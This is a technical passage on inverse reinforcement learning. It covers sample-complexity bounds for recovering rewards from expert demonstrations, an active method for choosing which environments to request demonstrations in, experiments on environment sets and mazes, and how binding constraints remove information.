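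Theorem 4.4 extends this to problems with a fixed number of steps and rewards that are weighted sums of d features. The curvature becomes a matrix, the second derivatives of the optimal value with respect to the weights. Once n passes the threshold, the squared error in the weights, measured with this matrix, is at most of order

d⋆ log(1/δ)/n,

plus a term that shrinks like 1/n². Here d⋆ is the effective dimension, which compares the variance of the expert's feature totals with the curvature. If the dynamics are deterministic and some reward in the class explains the expert, d⋆ equals βd.

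The classical large-sample formula for the expert's average loss under the reward recovered from n demonstrations is d⋆/(2n). With d⋆ = 36, this formula requires about 18,000 demonstrations to reach a loss of 0.001, while the formula in Theorem 5.1 requires 233 million. The comparison is rough because the newer result is for problems without constraints, measures loss over a whole trajectory, and applies only above its threshold. If the same rate held for the two stay/switch machines, the number of demonstrations required would fall from 10¹⁸ to roughly a billion.

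The paper's results also hold when the expert leaves some states unvisited and when there are infinitely many states and actions. If no reward in the class explains the expert exactly, the theorem compares the learner with the best reward in the class.

Theorem 4.5 gives a matching lower bound. Even if the learner knew that the true weights lay in a tiny region, every estimator would, for some weights in that region, have a squared error of at least order βd/n with probability at least one half. So when the dynamics are deterministic and some reward in the class explains the expert, no method can improve on the upper bound by more than logarithmic factors.

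With random transitions, d⋆ can be larger than βd, and the bounds no longer match. Suppose an expert chooses between two actions with equal probability, where the first leads to a special state half the time and the second never does. A learner who matches feature totals counts arrivals in the special state and infers the choices from them. A learner who uses maximum likelihood counts the choices directly and needs only a third as many demonstrations for the same accuracy. But under random transitions the likelihood problem is generally not convex in the reward, so the learner may be unable to solve it. It is still an open question whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

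### How informative a second environment is

In all these results, the experts' environments are given. Letting the learner choose them may reduce the amount of data needed far more than a better estimator would.

Suppose the learner in the stay/switch example already knows exactly the expert's policy in the original machine. Apart from a constant, the only unknown left is d, the difference in value between the two states. Its true value is 1. If the buttons are faulty with probability ε, the log-odds of pressing the button that originally led to state 1 are 0.5 − εd, as before, so increasing d by 1 lowers the log-odds by ε. One recorded choice therefore carries ε²p(1−p) of information about d, where p is the probability of pressing that button.

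| Second machine | Information about d per choice | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons faulty 1% of the time | 0.000024 | 4.2 million |
| Buttons faulty 10% of the time | 0.0024 | 42,000 |
| Buttons swapped | 0.235 | 430 |

The first machine requires 10,000 times as much data as the last. The principal angles between the machines give the same order, but unlike the information, they do not depend on the reward. If the expert almost always presses the same button, p(1−p) is close to zero and the learner finds out little, even if the angle is large.

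### A rule for choosing environments

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this idea into an algorithm. In each round, the learner asks the expert for m demonstrations under one of a finite set of available dynamics. This suits cases where the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the weight of an object but needs a skilled operator for every recording.

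The information from an environment is the curvature matrix of its optimal value at the true reward. The learner sums these matrices over the rounds. It then computes each available environment's information gain, which is the largest ratio of that environment's curvature to the accumulated curvature in any one direction.

The gain also bounds the loss in a given environment, which is roughly the squared reward error weighted by that environment's curvature. The data limit the squared error weighted by the accumulated curvature, and the gain is the worst-case ratio of the first quantity to the second. Transfer could therefore fail worst in the environment with the highest gain. That environment is also the most useful one to observe next, so the selection rule is to request the next demonstrations there.

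The selection rule has no guarantee at the start, because the curvature depends on the reward the learner is trying to find. The algorithm therefore first cycles through the available environments as a warm-up. Once its reward estimate is accurate enough, the estimated gains are correct up to a constant factor, and the learner switches to the selection rule.

Theorem 3.6 bounds the worst loss over the available environments after n rounds by

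d⋆ d_U/(nm), up to constants and logarithms,

where d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the available environments can reveal together. The paper scales d⋆ slightly differently from the one above. The bound assumes that the warm-up takes at most half of the rounds and that m is not too large.

The number of available environments doesn't appear in this bound, although it affects the length of the warm-up. Each time the learner picks an environment with a high gain, the accumulated information grows substantially in at least one direction. There are only d_U directions, so this cannot happen many times before every gain is low. For a learner that keeps cycling through the environments, the corresponding bound has the number of environments in place of d_U, because the learner may repeatedly return to environments that provide no new information.

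Theorem 3.7 extends the guarantee to environments outside the available set by adding a bias. The bias depends on how much the new environment's optimal policy responds to reward directions that no available environment reveals. If the learner can observe only the farmers from the earlier examples, and the target is an environment where planting trees brings rain, only a different set of environments could remove the bias.

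### Ten environments and a hundred mazes

The first experiments used the sets of ten environments described earlier, with one demonstration per round. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. In the "uniform" sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between all pairs of environments. In the "arbitrary" sets, the two environments were much more alike in some pairs than in others. The table shows means over 20 runs.

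| Method | Uniform sets | Arbitrary sets |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Warm-up, then selection rule | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Environment design (Buening and colleagues) | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Cycling through all ten | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Policy copied in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

The selection rule made little difference in the uniform sets, where it nearly cycled through the environments. In the arbitrary sets, it reduced the loss by about a third compared with cycling. It mostly chose environments that resembled many of the others, along with the most isolated one.

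In both kinds of set, copying the expert from one environment worked better than learning a reward in that same environment. An arbitrary choice among the rewards that explain one expert can perform worse than copying. In the arbitrary sets, copying from one environment performed nearly as well as cycling through all ten environments.

Theorem 3.6 does not explain the advantage over cycling here. Its bound is better than the bound for cycling only if there are more environments than identifiable reward directions, and with 20 states and five actions, there are almost certainly more than ten such directions.

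The second experiment gave the learner 100 mazes, each on a grid of 49 cells. The agent could move in four directions or wait, and earned a reward for waiting at any of three goals. The walls were random and made some mazes unsolvable by blocking off the goals. Without a warm-up, the selection rule needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that cycling reached with 100. With a warm-up, it caught up after about 60.

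The rule often chose unsolvable mazes. The learner does not know in advance that only the goals matter, so it has to find out that all the other cells are worth the same. In a solvable maze, the expert heads for a goal, and its behaviour reveals little about the cells it avoids. If the goals are out of reach and the rest of the maze is open, an entropy-regularized expert moves at random, which shows that it has no preference among the reachable cells. Curvature also tends to be highest when the expert acts randomly. In the two-action example, p(1−p) is 0.25 for an indifferent expert and 0.105 for a gap of 2. A human expert might stop moving in an unsolvable maze, and a learner that assumed entropy regularization would wrongly infer a preference for waiting.

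The version without a warm-up did best in both experiments, although the theorems do not cover it. One reason may be that the selection rule already starts with environments that reveal unexplored directions, which is what the warm-up is meant to do.

The theory also requires a very long warm-up. The information needed grows with the fourth power of the number of steps in a trajectory. For a ten-step problem with β = 1, feature vectors of length at most 1, and one demonstration per round, the formula gives more than 100,000 rounds at a failure probability of 0.05. The researchers could not compute the exact length because it depends on the true reward, so they used a third of the budget, about 33 rounds.

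### Choosing environments when a constraint may bind

Theorem 5.1 is the only guarantee in this section that covers constraints. But the idea of measuring information by curvature also applies to constrained problems, and the following is a deduction from the theorem on binding constraints.

If a constraint binds with a positive multiplier, adding a small multiple t of its cost to the reward leaves the policy unchanged and changes the optimal value by exactly t times the threshold. The optimal value is linear in t, so its curvature is zero. An environment where the constraint binds therefore gives no information in the direction of the constraint's cost, even if it is very informative about everything else.

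In the hazard example, action 2 leads with probability p to a state whose share of time is capped at 0.125. Suppose the learner knows that action 2 has reward 2 and wants to estimate h, the expert's per-step dislike of the hazard state itself, whose true value is zero. While the cap is slack, h lowers the log-odds of action 2 by ph, so the information about h grows with p². At p ≈ 0.284 the cap starts to bind, and the information drops to zero.

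| p | Cap | Demonstrations needed for a standard error of 0.5 in h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Slack | 3,800 |
| 0.28 | Slack | 490 |
| 0.50 | Binds | No number is enough |
| 1.00 | Binds | No number is enough |

The best environment is just short of the point where the cap begins to bind. A learner who ignored the cap when computing the curvature would choose p = 1 or p = 0.5 and learn nothing about h. Choosing p well requires knowing where the cap begins to bind, which again depends on the unknown reward. The learner can at least check its choice afterwards. If the expert's time in the hazard state is clearly below 0.125, the cap was slack and the demonstrations carry information about h.
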